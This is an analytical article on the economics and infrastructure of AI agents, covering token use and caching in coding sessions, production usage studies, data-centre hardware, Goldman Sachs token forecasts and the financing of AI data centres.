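Both studies used equipment well behind what the largest AI companies run. AgentPerfBench's newest GPU, the H100, dates from 2022, and the others (the A100 and two gaming cards) are older. It tested open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1 from 2024 and Mixtral from 2023. It also ran everything on single machines, while large providers spread a model over many. The pattern follows from how language models work, so it should carry over, but the drop from 13.5 to 2.4 requests per second was measured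 for one small model on one GPU.

### What raises or cuts the multiple

An agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task from one run to the next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software faults from SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive run of a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

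Retries like these are costly because they happen late, when the context is long. If the agent in the example fails after 50 steps and tries again for another 50 in the same session, the total cost on Opus 4.6 is $4.10, compared with $2.90 for two separate sessions. Models also tend to use more tokens on problems they can't solve. On 100 problems that all eight models failed, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens per problem than on those that all eight solved, while OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

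It is also hard to predict which tasks will use the most tokens. About 7% of the problems that experts thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When the researchers asked the models to estimate their own usage beforehand, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual usage never exceeded 0.39. However, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a study from August 2026, found that a cheap trial run could predict the cost of a new task, and that for some tasks a more careful description of the job cut token use substantially.

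Harnesses limit the growth by replacing the record of a session with a much shorter summary. Codex does this when a session passes a set length. Suppose the example agent replaces 25,000 tokens of history with a 2,000-token summary after step 25. The total it reads drops by 31%, to about 1.19 million tokens, but the cost on Opus 4.6 drops by only 14%, to $1.24, because the tokens it avoids are the cheap cached ones. If the summary leaves out something the agent needs, the agent has to find it again, which loses part of the saving.

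Subagents are extra agents that a lead agent starts to do parts of a job, each with its own context. They can also reduce reading. If five subagents take ten steps each and the lead agent takes six steps to direct them, together they read 800,000 tokens, less than half of what the single agent reads. But each subagent begins with an opening text that the server may not have stored, so new input nearly doubles and the cost falls only to $1.31.

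Subagents make it easy to start far more work, though. Anthropic says that in its testing Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand subagents taking ten steps each would read 145 million tokens, about 300,000 times as many as a chat question uses. At Fable's prices, that would cost about $295, which might be excellent value for a week's engineering.

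The most obvious way to save money is to use a smaller model. The whole example task costs 29 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fifth of the Opus 4.6 price, and Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks. But switching models in the middle of a session can cost more, because the smaller model can't use the larger one's cache. Handing just step 25 to Haiku means processing 34,000 tokens afresh, which costs about 4.4 cents, compared with 2.8 cents on Opus 4.6. A harness therefore loses money if it alternates between models on every routine step, but it can save money by giving a small model a separate piece of work with a short context.

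### Where "1,000 times" comes from

Articles on AI's demand for chips and power often say that agents use 1,000 times more tokens than chatbots. The research behind the figure is the study by Bai and colleagues, from April 2026. Its abstract says that agentic coding uses 1,000 times more tokens than "code reasoning and code chat". The body of the paper gives the two comparisons separately: 1,200 times a conversation of several messages about code, and 3,500 times a single coding puzzle answered without tools. (The paper calls the growth in input "exponential", but it is quadratic, as the formula shows.)

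Jensen Huang was using the same number before the study came out. He said at a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that agents had raised token consumption 1,000 times, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO Says OpenClaw Did in 3 Weeks What Linux Took 30*. In *Jensen Huang* (2026), Morgan Stanley's own account of the talk, agents use up to a million times more tokens than an ordinary prompt. R&D World quotes him on a 10,000-fold rise in computation in two years, with a 100-fold increase from reasoning models multiplied by another 100-fold increase from agents. In May he told an audience that agents needed "like 1,000x more" computation than generative AI, according to the transcript in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026).

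Quartz credited the figure to Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and wrote that the study "puts hard numbers on a cost problem". Several authors are at Stanford, though the first author is at the University of Michigan. The study measured token use on one coding benchmark and provides much less evidence about cost.

The figure of 1,000 times as many tokens is about right for a coding or terminal task compared with a single chat question. The example task uses 3,600 times as many, and AgentPerfBench's medians are 1,750 and 980 times. The figure is far too high for the short computer-use tasks, which use 24 times as many. A single session that kept growing as in the example, with no summarising, would reach a million times as many after about 980 steps, just within the million-token context of the current Claude models. It would cost about $250 on Opus 4.6, or 30,000 times as much as the chat question.

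Huang's claim in May of 1,000 times as much computation is too high for a typical task. It matches the example only if the server caches nothing, in which case the task costs 1,055 times as much as the question on Opus 4.6. With caching, the task costs 100 to 170 times as much, and AgentPerfBench's throughput figures imply a multiple of 40 to 280. Neither estimate measures what a large provider spends, because prices include a profit margin and the throughput figures come from small models. But the two estimates are independent, and both are several times lower than Huang's.

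Chat answers are getting more expensive too. AgentPerfBench's chat questions come from a 2023 collection that predates reasoning models. A reasoning model might write 3,000 tokens to answer the same question, most of them intermediate reasoning. On Opus 4.6 that answer costs about 7.6 cents, and the example task costs only 19 times as much. Reasoning also adds to what an agent writes at each step, so the true multiple would be higher than 19, by an amount that depends on the model and its settings.

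## A day of agent sessions on production servers

The costs so far assume that an agent works without a break. Real sessions stop for minutes or hours while the user reads or is away, and the unfinished work has to be stored in the meantime. Chang and colleagues studied both situations in AgentSysBench, the test suite built around their ten applications. Besides the controlled runs, they analysed 24 hours of records from three products in real use: a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a service that searches the web to answer questions (141,376) and a general office assistant (2,386).

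They don't name the products, and one day is a small sample. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a good check on the one-day data because it covers 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million US users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, during one week of June 2026. Weekend sessions were fewer but longer, averaging 27 to 33 model calls, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays.

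### Where the time goes

In the controlled runs, tools and sandboxes took about as much time as the model, or more, in five of the ten applications. An agent that operates ordinary desktop programs spent over 70% of its time in the sandbox holding the desktop, and one that does machine-learning research spent 90% running experiments. Coding tasks often lasted more than ten minutes and research tasks several hours.

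The model runs on GPUs, but most of this extra work needs other hardware. Compiling a program or running its tests uses ordinary processors (CPUs), and searching documents needs main memory to hold a database of them. These parts also have to send each other data. The desktop agent sends a detailed picture of the screen at every step, and a single deep-research request moves more than 20 megabytes of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search program uses to compare texts by meaning.

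All this is in addition to the GPU work. While one agent waits for its tests, the GPU processes other users' requests, so an agent that spends 70% of its time in a sandbox doesn't need 70% less GPU computing.

The split between model time and tool time also depends on the researchers' setup. When they ran the desktop agent's model on their own server, it took 7 milliseconds per output token with one request at a time and 30 with four, which was enough to make the model the slowest part. The type of request matters too. With Claude Code, the model accounted for up to 90% of the time on questions about films or databases, while tools accounted for up to 84% on jobs involving maps or Wikipedia.

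In two other studies, coding agents spent slightly more than half of their time outside the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 tasks and found that tool calls and sandbox startup took 55 to 60% of the time. In *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues published records of their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, from 43 developers over about eight months. Tools took 59.8% of the time between an instruction and the agent's final reply.

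In the median Copilot session with more than one turn, the model was running for 13.7% of the time and tools for only 2.0%. The apparent conflict with the other measurements probably comes mostly from the choice of average. Copilot's median tool call took 0.17 seconds, because most calls just open or search a file, but the mean was 16.7 seconds, because a few builds and test runs take many minutes. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same mean, 16.8 seconds, and calls of over a minute made up 4% of their tool calls but 85% of the tool time. Copilot's median model call took 5.3 seconds. A typical Copilot user therefore waits longer for the model than for tools, but total tool time across all sessions could easily exceed total model time.

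### What a session keeps in memory

An unfinished session takes up memory in three ways. The server keeps a prefix cache, which it can delete safely, though rebuilding it takes a lot of computation. It must also keep edited files, installed packages and document databases, or the agent loses its work. Commands need memory while they run.

The cached results for one Claude Code session running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 took up to 11 GB of GPU memory. The size depends on the model. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for a 128,000-token input at about 32 GB on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, or two-fifths of an H100's memory.

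Long agent sessions also slow down other people's requests on the same server, including short questions. A GPU writes the next token for a whole batch of requests together and has to read the cached results for each one, so a long context delays the whole batch. Chang and colleagues ran a request with a 10,000-token context alone and measured 8 milliseconds per output token. Adding one request with a 128,000-token context raised that to 11 milliseconds, and adding two raised it to 14.

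The median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 GB of memory and the largest at 28 GB, during compilation and tests. A thousand sandboxes at the median peak would need 0.8 terabytes, while reserving the maximum for each would take 28 terabytes, nearly all of it unused at any moment. *AgentCgroup* finds that memory, rather than processor time, limits the number of sandboxes on a machine. Its agents needed a steady 185 MB or so, with bursts of up to 15.4 times the average. Memory and processor needs varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs of the same task, so an operator can't simply look up what a job will need.

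*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that sandboxes' CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time and their memory more than 50%, but both figures fell below 20% during tool calls. Because sandboxes are idle so often, it is efficient to run many on one machine. To train models, DeepSeek ran up to 1,048 containers (a lightweight type of sandbox) at once on one machine, with a median life of 17 minutes, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). Sharing machines is harder when serving users, because a company can't let customers' agents interfere with each other.

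When tools run on the user's own laptop, as they often do with coding agents, their work doesn't load a data centre. It does when the agent runs in the cloud, where a user can start several long jobs and switch the laptop off. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted platforms, including those for Codex and Claude Code, usually give each agent its own small virtual machine, which holds the harness, the files and the running tools. The growth in demand for CPUs therefore depends on how many people use hosted agents, not only on how many use agents.

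### Waiting for the user

In the median session, the unnamed coding agent was running the model or a tool only 20% of the time. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight. Similarly, Copilot users were idle for 80.1% of the median multi-turn session. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for people took up 92.3% of all session time, but a few sessions left open for days account for much of that. Capping each pause at an hour lowers the share to 64.3%.

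These pauses are expensive because of the cache. At step 261 of one coding session, the model read 166,721 tokens to write 151. If step 260 had ended only a few seconds before step 261 began, nearly all of the text it read would come from the cache, and the step would cost about 9 cents at the Claude Opus 4.6 prices used above.

If the agent had instead stopped after step 260 to ask for approval and the user had answered seven minutes later, the product's five-minute cache would have expired. The server would have had to run prefill on the whole history again, and the next step would have cost about $1.05 for the same 151 tokens, twelve times as much as without the delay.

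Such expiries occurred at least once in 59.4% of the coding sessions. Chang and colleagues estimate that they caused 55.9% of all tokens written to the cache and 31.5% of the total cost. They applied Opus 4.6 prices to the product's token counts, so the cost is what a customer would pay Anthropic for the same traffic, and the product's owner may have paid a very different amount. If the 31.5% is the full charge for the reread text, a cache that never expired would save about 29% of the total cost, because the customer would still pay for cached reads.

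Zhu and colleagues put the possible saving in their own records much lower, at no more than 12.8%. One likely reason is that their caches often lasted longer. Misses began after five minutes of waiting but became almost certain only after an hour. The cost of pauses therefore depends partly on how long a provider keeps the cache.

Keeping cached data longer takes more memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that raising the expiry time from five minutes to an hour would increase the share of input read from the cache from about 94% to 98.6%. But paused sessions would then hold about five times as much cached data as active ones, up from about twice as much.

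Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, worked out the same trade-off for a Microsoft 365 deep-research agent, using 691,293 sessions from eight days in June. Keeping the results for every open session would take 502 terabytes at peak, the entire memory of about 6,300 H100s. The model would be running for only 5.6% of the time the data was stored. Deleting a session's results after an idle hour would cut the total to 141 terabytes and raise the share of model calls that had to reread everything only from 4.07% to 4.53%. With a five-minute limit, that share would be 6.7%.

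The terabyte figures are rough. Microsoft keeps the details of its models confidential, so Arya and colleagues assumed the memory layout of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. A model that stores half as much per token would need half the memory. The percentages of calls don't depend on this assumption.

A harness can also keep the cache alive by sending a small request every few minutes, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. For the session at step 261, each refresh would cost about 8 cents, so refreshing is cheaper than rereading if the user comes back within about an hour. However, the provider has to store the data in the meantime, and if every harness did this, providers would probably raise the price of cached reads.

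### Why cache hit rates run from 99% to 1%

The hit rate is the share of input tokens that the server reads from its cache. Claude Code, like Codex, adds to the end of its record, and its hit rate reached up to 99% in the controlled runs. An open-source deep-research agent restructures its input at each step, often with newly fetched documents, and its hit rate was 1% or less.

Research tasks can use a cache, since Microsoft's deep-research agent reads 80% of its input from one. The other program's low cache rate comes from the way it assembles its text. So two agents that do the same job with the same number of tokens could need very different amounts of computing.

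In Copilot, about 90% of the input came from the cache on average. The rate fell to 55% on the first model call after a new instruction, and to 8% if the model had also changed. Most of these model changes were reactions to errors or usage limits. Moving a session to other servers also reduces cache reuse. Microsoft's deep-research agent reused 89% of its input when it stayed on the same group of servers between calls, but only 29% when it moved to another group in the same region running the same model.

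Wang and colleagues, who include staff at Alibaba, studied two of the company's clusters serving a paid coding product during two busy hours in May. With unlimited cache space, over 80% of the input would be reusable. About 90% of the reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds, so a five-minute cache catches most of it. The cost of expiries comes from a small number of very large rereads.

| Records | Period | Sessions | Input read from cache | Time spent waiting |
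|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed coding agent | 1 day | 35,037 | not given | 80% of the median session |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 week | 13.5 million | about 90% | 80% of the median multi-turn session |
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | about 8 months | 4,265 | 95.7% | 92% of all session time |
| Microsoft 365 deep research | 8 days | 691,293 | 80% | 94% of the time, if tool runs count as waiting |
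| Alibaba coding clusters | 2 hours | not given | over 80% (upper limit) | not given |

The long waits and heavy reuse appear in every dataset that measures them, across different companies and models, so they are probably general features of agent work. The 31.5% figure is much less certain because it depends on one product's expiry time and another company's prices. Four of the five datasets also cover only coding, where the agent adds to one long record. Microsoft's ordinary workplace chat, which also uses some tools, reads only 27% of its input from the cache.

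### Summaries and repeated searches

The unnamed coding agent replaced a long context with a summary 3,170 times during the day, about nine times per hundred sessions. Each time, the model read 176,000 tokens, wrote 5,000 and took 156 seconds on average. Nearly every summary cut the context by more than 70%.

At Opus 4.6 prices, an average summary costs about 21 cents if the old context is still in the cache and about $1.23 if it has expired. Caching the new, shorter text costs up to another 33 cents. Each later step costs about 6 cents less, so a summary made before the cache expires pays for itself after about eight steps. Near the end of a task, a summary costs more than it saves. Only 7.8% of Copilot sessions needed a summary, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens.

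Chang and colleagues count summaries as part of a "control-plane tax", along with extra model calls for safety checks and for detecting agents stuck in loops. The extra calls add little to this tax in their data. The 2,684 calls across 35,037 sessions used 6.5 million input tokens in total, while summarizing used about 560 million.

Agents often repeat web searches made in other sessions. The question-answering service made 373,678 searches in one day. Of the distinct queries, 27% came up more than once, and these accounted for 67.3% of all searches. The office assistant's web page fetches followed the same pattern, with 24% of the addresses accounting for 64% of the fetches.

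### What four trial changes gained

The researchers also tried four ways of making agents cheaper or faster, each on its own.

Storing search results for ten minutes so that repeated queries could reuse them removed 35.2% of repeat searches. From the figures above, repeats made up about 55% of all searches, so the change removed about 19% of the total, which agrees with the 19.3% drop in total search time. That saved 27 hours over the day, or about 0.7 seconds per session. Saving on fees to an outside search company could matter more than saving time. A provider would also have to avoid returning outdated results and prevent one customer's searches from leaking to another.

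Giving each kind of task its own servers cut the average response time by 29 to 40% with the same number of GPUs, because short jobs no longer waited behind long ones. A small query that took 5.6 milliseconds on its own took 200 milliseconds when it had to queue behind large documents.

Putting the document database on the same machine as the program that computes the embeddings made responses 2.8 times faster under light load and 4.5 times faster under heavy load. The comparison system put each part on a separate machine and spent 67.5% of its time sending data between them, so a sensibly arranged system would gain less from this change. Both experiments also used pipelines that look up documents and answer from them, which have little in common with a coding agent that runs for an hour.

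The most promising change for long sessions was moving a sandbox out of memory while it was idle. In a coding agent, this cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6 and peak use by a factor of 2.1, and slowed tasks by less than 0.5%. The prototype moved the sandbox out when a model call ran past a set time and brought it back for the next tool call. It was never tested on the pauses in the production records, when the user is away and may not return until the next morning. Moving sandboxes out during these much longer pauses could save more memory, but the system would have to keep the files safe for hours and restore them quickly when the user returned.

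## The chips and data centres being built for agents

An agent session uses GPUs in short bursts, holds memory while the user is away and runs its tools on ordinary processors. Chip makers now sell equipment for each of those jobs, and cloud companies are borrowing heavily to buy it. Nvidia sells the most, and its executives have cited agents as a source of demand since 2025.

### Nvidia's results

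Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

These were the first results since Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his personal conduct. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company for now. She raised the forecast for revenue growth in the year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), the big cloud companies put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

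Customers clearly want more computing, but the results don't show how much of it is for agents. The $107.6 billion also pays for training models, for chatbots and for older uses of GPUs such as recommending videos. When Huang denied in November 2025 that AI was a bubble, he pointed to three changes, according to the brokerage LongPort, and the arrival of agents and robots was one of them. The other two were companies moving ordinary computing onto GPUs and generative AI replacing older machine learning.

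On the same call, Nvidia's executives forecast that the whole industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The five largest US cloud and AI infrastructure companies have committed $660 billion to $690 billion of capital spending for 2026, nearly twice the 2025 level, according to Futurum Group figures in Quartz. If those five were the whole industry, spending would have to grow by 45 to 56% a year until 2030 to reach Nvidia's forecast. Other companies are building too, so the industry is starting from a higher level and the required growth is somewhat slower.

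### What each machine does

The main Vera Rubin product, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs that work as one large computer. The GPUs do both prefill and decode. Each has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the H100 that Lau and colleagues tested. An H100 running their small model had room for about 14 coding sessions of 32,000 tokens, and a Rubin GPU would have room for about 61. Both numbers would be lower for the largest models, which take up far more memory, but the difference shows why a company that serves agents would pay for memory as well as speed.

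At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia presented racks to go beside the NVL72 and marketed the whole set for agents. One of the new racks holds chips based on the designs of Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025. These chips keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, which is very fast but small, so one model has to be spread over many chips.

| Part of an agent's work | What usually limits it | Nvidia's equipment |
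|---|---|---|
| Prefill (reading new input) | Arithmetic speed | Rubin GPUs |
| Decode (writing output) | Speed of memory | Rubin GPUs, or Groq-based chips for the fastest replies |
| Cached results of paused sessions | Amount of memory | GPU memory, then a storage rack |
| Tools and sandboxes | CPUs and main memory | Vera CPU racks |

The storage rack helps most during the pauses described in the last section, because a server that can move cached results to cheaper storage has less need to delete them. The gain depends on how quickly the server can load them back.

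The Vera CPU rack is the product most directly linked to agents, since it contains no GPUs and can run thousands of tools and sandboxes. But in November 2026 Nvidia also began selling a version for scientific computing, which it recommends for modelling, simulation and "agentic science". Sales of the rack will therefore be an unreliable guide to how much agents are used.

Google makes similar arguments for its own chips. In July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai (2026), who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, named two versions of Google's latest AI processor, the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference. He also promoted a new "agent-optimized" CPU, Axion, which he said offers 30% better performance per dollar than "peer offerings". He didn't name the rival products or the test in these remarks.

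### Demand for ordinary processors

AMD, which sells both CPUs and GPUs, has made the strongest claims about CPUs. A server for chatbots typically had one CPU for every four or eight GPUs. AMD now says that agents are moving the ratio towards one to one, and in some cases to more CPUs than GPUs. Quartz reports that in less than six months AMD raised its forecast for annual growth in the server CPU market from 18% to more than 35%, which would make the market worth over $120 billion in 2030.

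AMD's revision added roughly $59 billion a year to its 2030 forecast. A market that reaches $120 billion after five years of 35% growth starts at about $27 billion, and at the old rate of 18% it would have reached about $61 billion. Morgan Stanley independently estimates that agents will add between $32.5 billion and $60 billion to demand for data-centre CPUs by 2030, so AMD's revision is close to the top of that range. But AMD's figure also includes CPUs that have nothing to do with agents.

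Even $120 billion is small beside the GPU business, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue nearly reached that in a single quarter. With one CPU for every GPU, most of the money would still go to GPUs, because a GPU costs much more than a CPU.

The ratio also depends on how the manufacturer designs the server. Nvidia's previous large rack, announced in March 2024, already had one CPU for every two GPUs, and the NVL72 in the Vera Rubin generation keeps that ratio. A data centre that switched from older servers to these racks would raise its share of CPUs even if it ran no agents. Adding racks of CPUs for sandboxes would raise the share further, but a count of CPUs inside the GPU racks would not include those CPUs.

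The measurements in the last section support the direction of AMD's claim but not any particular ratio, because idle sandboxes can share processors and many tools run on users' laptops. AMD, which sells processors, expects a one-to-one ratio, but confirming it would take a count of the processors that serve agents in working data centres. Investors have nonetheless extended the idea to other CPU companies. Zafar, in *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040*, mentions new optimism about Intel and Arm as well as AMD.

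Computing capacity is scarce. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained". In the investment bank Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), analyst Jim Schneider predicted a chip shortage of 12 to 18 months. A new chip factory can take three years to build. Schneider thinks there would be plenty of capacity if people used only chatbots.

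Shortages can exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect to wait tend to order early and order more than they need. Sung Cho, an investor at Goldman Sachs, sees the supply constraint as good news because demand that suppliers can't meet in one year has to be met over several. His reasoning holds if customers still want the computing capacity when it arrives.

### Why the spending depends on agents

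Frank Long of Goldman Sachs argued in *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* (2025) that chatbots alone can't justify the data centres. He assumed that people would ask chatbots 5 trillion questions a year, as many as they ask Google's search engine. At about half a cent per question, the model companies would earn $27 billion a year. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were planning $315 billion of capital spending for 2025 alone.

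The gap would then widen. If the cost of computing fell a thousandfold over ten years, which Long thought conceivable, the computing for all 5 trillion answers would cost less than $1 billion a year. The investment makes sense only if people take up something that uses far more computing. Long's candidates were agents, reasoning models and robots.

This explains why companies that have already spent the money would want agents to succeed, but it isn't evidence that people will use them. Long's argument about chat also looks weaker than it did. Long assumed answers of about 1,500 tokens at the prices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A 3,000-token answer from a reasoning model costs about 7.6 cents at Claude Opus 4.6 prices, so 5 trillion such answers a year would cost $380 billion. Few people would pay that much for casual questions, and cheaper models would lower the total. But now that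 many chatbots reason before they answer, chat could fill many more data centres than Long allowed for.

### How much computing goes to inference

Data centres also train models and run experiments, so agents can account for a large share of inference but a modest share of all computing. In February 2024, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that about 40% of the company's data-centre revenue over the previous year was for inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and most of the rest to research and training.

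Both figures predate Claude Code, and neither separates agents from chatbots. If, for example, inference took 40% of a company's computing today and agents took half of that, agents would use a fifth of the total.

Some training also counts as computing for agents. Companies train models for agent work by having them repeatedly attempt tasks in sandboxes, as DeepSeek does with its thousand containers on a machine. They do this because they expect to sell agents, so the training uses GPUs and CPUs whether or not anyone is using an agent yet. Investment in agents could therefore be larger than their current use requires, and a company could quickly cut this training if its expectations changed.

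### Goldman's 24-fold forecast

Goldman expects the number of tokens that AI models process to rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month (a quadrillion is a million billion). News reports usually add that AI queries will rise from 5 billion to 23 billion a day, with agents accounting for about 30% of them. Since tokens would grow 24-fold and queries only 4.6-fold, the average query in 2030 would seem to use about five times as many tokens as now.

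That calculation mixes different things. The 5 billion queries are from 2025, while the token count starts in 2026. The queries come from consumers, while the tokens include agents that companies run. Quartz ran the two forecasts together in one sentence and gave no separate starting year for the queries. The longer extracts from the bank's report that appear in Langer (2026), in *Ny stor analyse af næste fase i AI-revolutionen*, a Danish business article, show how the forecast fits together:

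| Source of tokens | Quadrillion a month |
|---|---|
| All use in 2026 | about 5 |
| Consumer agents added by 2030 | about 60 |
| Company agents added by 2030 | about 56 |
| Total in 2030 | about 120 |

Nearly all of the growth comes from agents. If they handle 30% of 23 billion daily queries, they receive 6.9 billion a day, or about 207 billion a month. Consumer agents would therefore use about 290,000 tokens per query, about 170 times the 1,715 that Goldman gives for an average query in 2025.

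Goldman got its token counts by designing simple agents on paper and adding up the tokens used at each step. An agent that books a trip, for example, has to work out what the user wants, search for flights and hotels, rank them, respond to feedback and check availability. Most of the expected growth in consumer use comes from "always-on" agents, which monitor a person's email or calendar all day and use far more tokens than an agent that does one task on request and then stops.

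The median computer-use session in AgentPerfBench took about 11,900 tokens. If consumer agents used that many per request, they would add only about 2.5 quadrillion tokens a month instead of 60 quadrillion, and total use would grow about 13-fold. This estimate is probably too low because the benchmark's desktop tasks are short and its models small, but it shows how heavily the forecast relies on agents that run continuously.

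The forecast for companies depends mainly on adoption. Goldman expects 12% of knowledge workers to use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040. It drew on a database of how 101 technologies spread through 161 countries, and it expects agents to reach their peak in about 15 years, compared with more than 25 for the median technology. It expects the faster pace because agents need no physical distribution and newer technologies seem to spread more quickly. If adoption reached 6% in 2030 instead of 12%, company agents would add 28 quadrillion tokens a month. With the lower consumer figure as well, total token use would still grow about sevenfold in four years.

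Goldman's token counts for individual jobs look more reasonable. Its coding agent uses about 7 million tokens and costs about $13 a day, equivalent to roughly four of the 50-step coding tasks described above. Its call-centre agent uses only 2 million tokens but costs about $92 because processing live speech is expensive, and Goldman considers that more expensive than outsourced human staff. So the number of tokens is a poor guide to which jobs agents will take over, and companies may automate jobs that use more tokens first.

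In the public version of the forecast, Schneider says daily queries to language models will grow by 40% a year to 11 billion in 2030, less than half the 23 billion figure. The larger figure probably includes AI answers in search engines, which the full report counts among consumer AI queries. If so, the forecasts measure different things and both could be right, but anyone who quotes one should say which.

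### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Schneider also says that chip improvements cut the cost of processing a token by 60 to 70% a year. Over four years, a 60% annual fall leaves 2.6% of the original cost, and a 70% fall leaves 0.8%. Multiplied by 24 times as many tokens, the total cost of processing them in 2030 would be between 19 and 61% of the 2026 total. **By Goldman's own figures, the world could serve 24 times as many tokens for less money than it spends now.**

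If token use rises 24-fold as forecast, the cost per token would have to fall by 55% a year for the total cost to stay the same. If it fell by 40% a year, the total would roughly triple. The forecast therefore doesn't by itself justify more spending on data centres, let alone $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year.

Actual costs will probably fall more slowly than the best new chips would allow, because data centres keep older chips for years and customers move to more expensive models. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.25 for an older, smaller model, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). A company that switched from the small model to the large one would pay about 24 times as much for the same number of tokens. McKinsey finds that companies' total spending on AI is rising sharply even as the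 price per token falls.

Caching, however, reduces the computing needed per token. In the 50-step coding task, the average token cost about a twentieth as much as in the chat exchange. If most of the growth in tokens comes from agents, as Goldman expects, computing will grow much more slowly than the token count.

Goldman's forecast for growth in electricity use is also much lower. It expects data centres to use 175% more power in 2030 than in 2023, or 2.75 times as much. That total includes ordinary data centres, so AI's use should grow faster. But the bank clearly expects each unit of electricity to process many more tokens.

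Goldman's argument to investors depends on token prices. For several years the leading models' prices fell by about 40% a year, but they have now levelled off and in some cases risen. If costs keep falling and prices don't, cloud companies and model developers will make more money on every token and find it easier to sustain their spending. OpenAI's prices fit this argument so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, more than GPT-5.5 did in July. But Anthropic charges less for Opus 5.5 than it did for Opus 4.6. Goldman accepts that competition could push prices down faster than costs, especially for simple chatbots.

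Goldman expects company agents to peak in 2040, when they would do work equal to 1.4 trillion hours of human labour a year and bring in about $220 billion a year for AI infrastructure. That revenue is about 16 cents per hour of work, and only a third of what five companies plan to spend in 2026. Consumer agents, chatbots, training and ordinary cloud services would have to pay for the rest.

### Borrowing against future profits

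The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns about how companies are paying for AI chips and data centres. It accepts that AI investment has supported global growth, but calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. The sale is real, but if the AI company's income falls short, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment.

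The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds that financially strong companies will issue this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The total also equals nearly half of the capital spending that the five largest companies plan, though they may use some of the bond money for other things.

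The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The total includes leases, promises to buy equipment, guarantees and backup loans as well as existing debt. The companies may not have to pay all of it, since a guarantee costs nothing if the borrower repays. But it is about six times the five companies' capital spending for this year, and they would have to pay much of it even if the data centres were not busy.

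Investors' uncertainty about how much of the spending will turn into profit has already made markets more volatile. The Bank describes repeated swings in what they expect AI companies to earn. Cloud companies sign leases that last for years, but customers can stop using an agent as soon as they get the bill.

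## Why GitHub stopped charging a flat fee for Copilot

For most of 2025, a programmer could pay the same for an afternoon of an agent's work as for a one-line question. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where developers store and share code, priced its assistant Copilot that way until June 2026, when it started charging by the token.

### What a "premium request" bought

Copilot went on general sale in June 2022 at $10 a month. It did code completion, suggesting the next few lines while a programmer typed. Each suggestion is a short model call that happens only when someone is at the keyboard. GitHub added a chat window in 2023 and, in 2025, agents that could change a whole project on their own.

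Stronger models cost more to run, so in June 2025 GitHub began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests" for them. Paying customers could still use two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, outside the allowance (GitHub, 2025), but developers were angry, according to ITPro. A prompt used one premium request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three on Claude Opus 4.6, according to All Things How.

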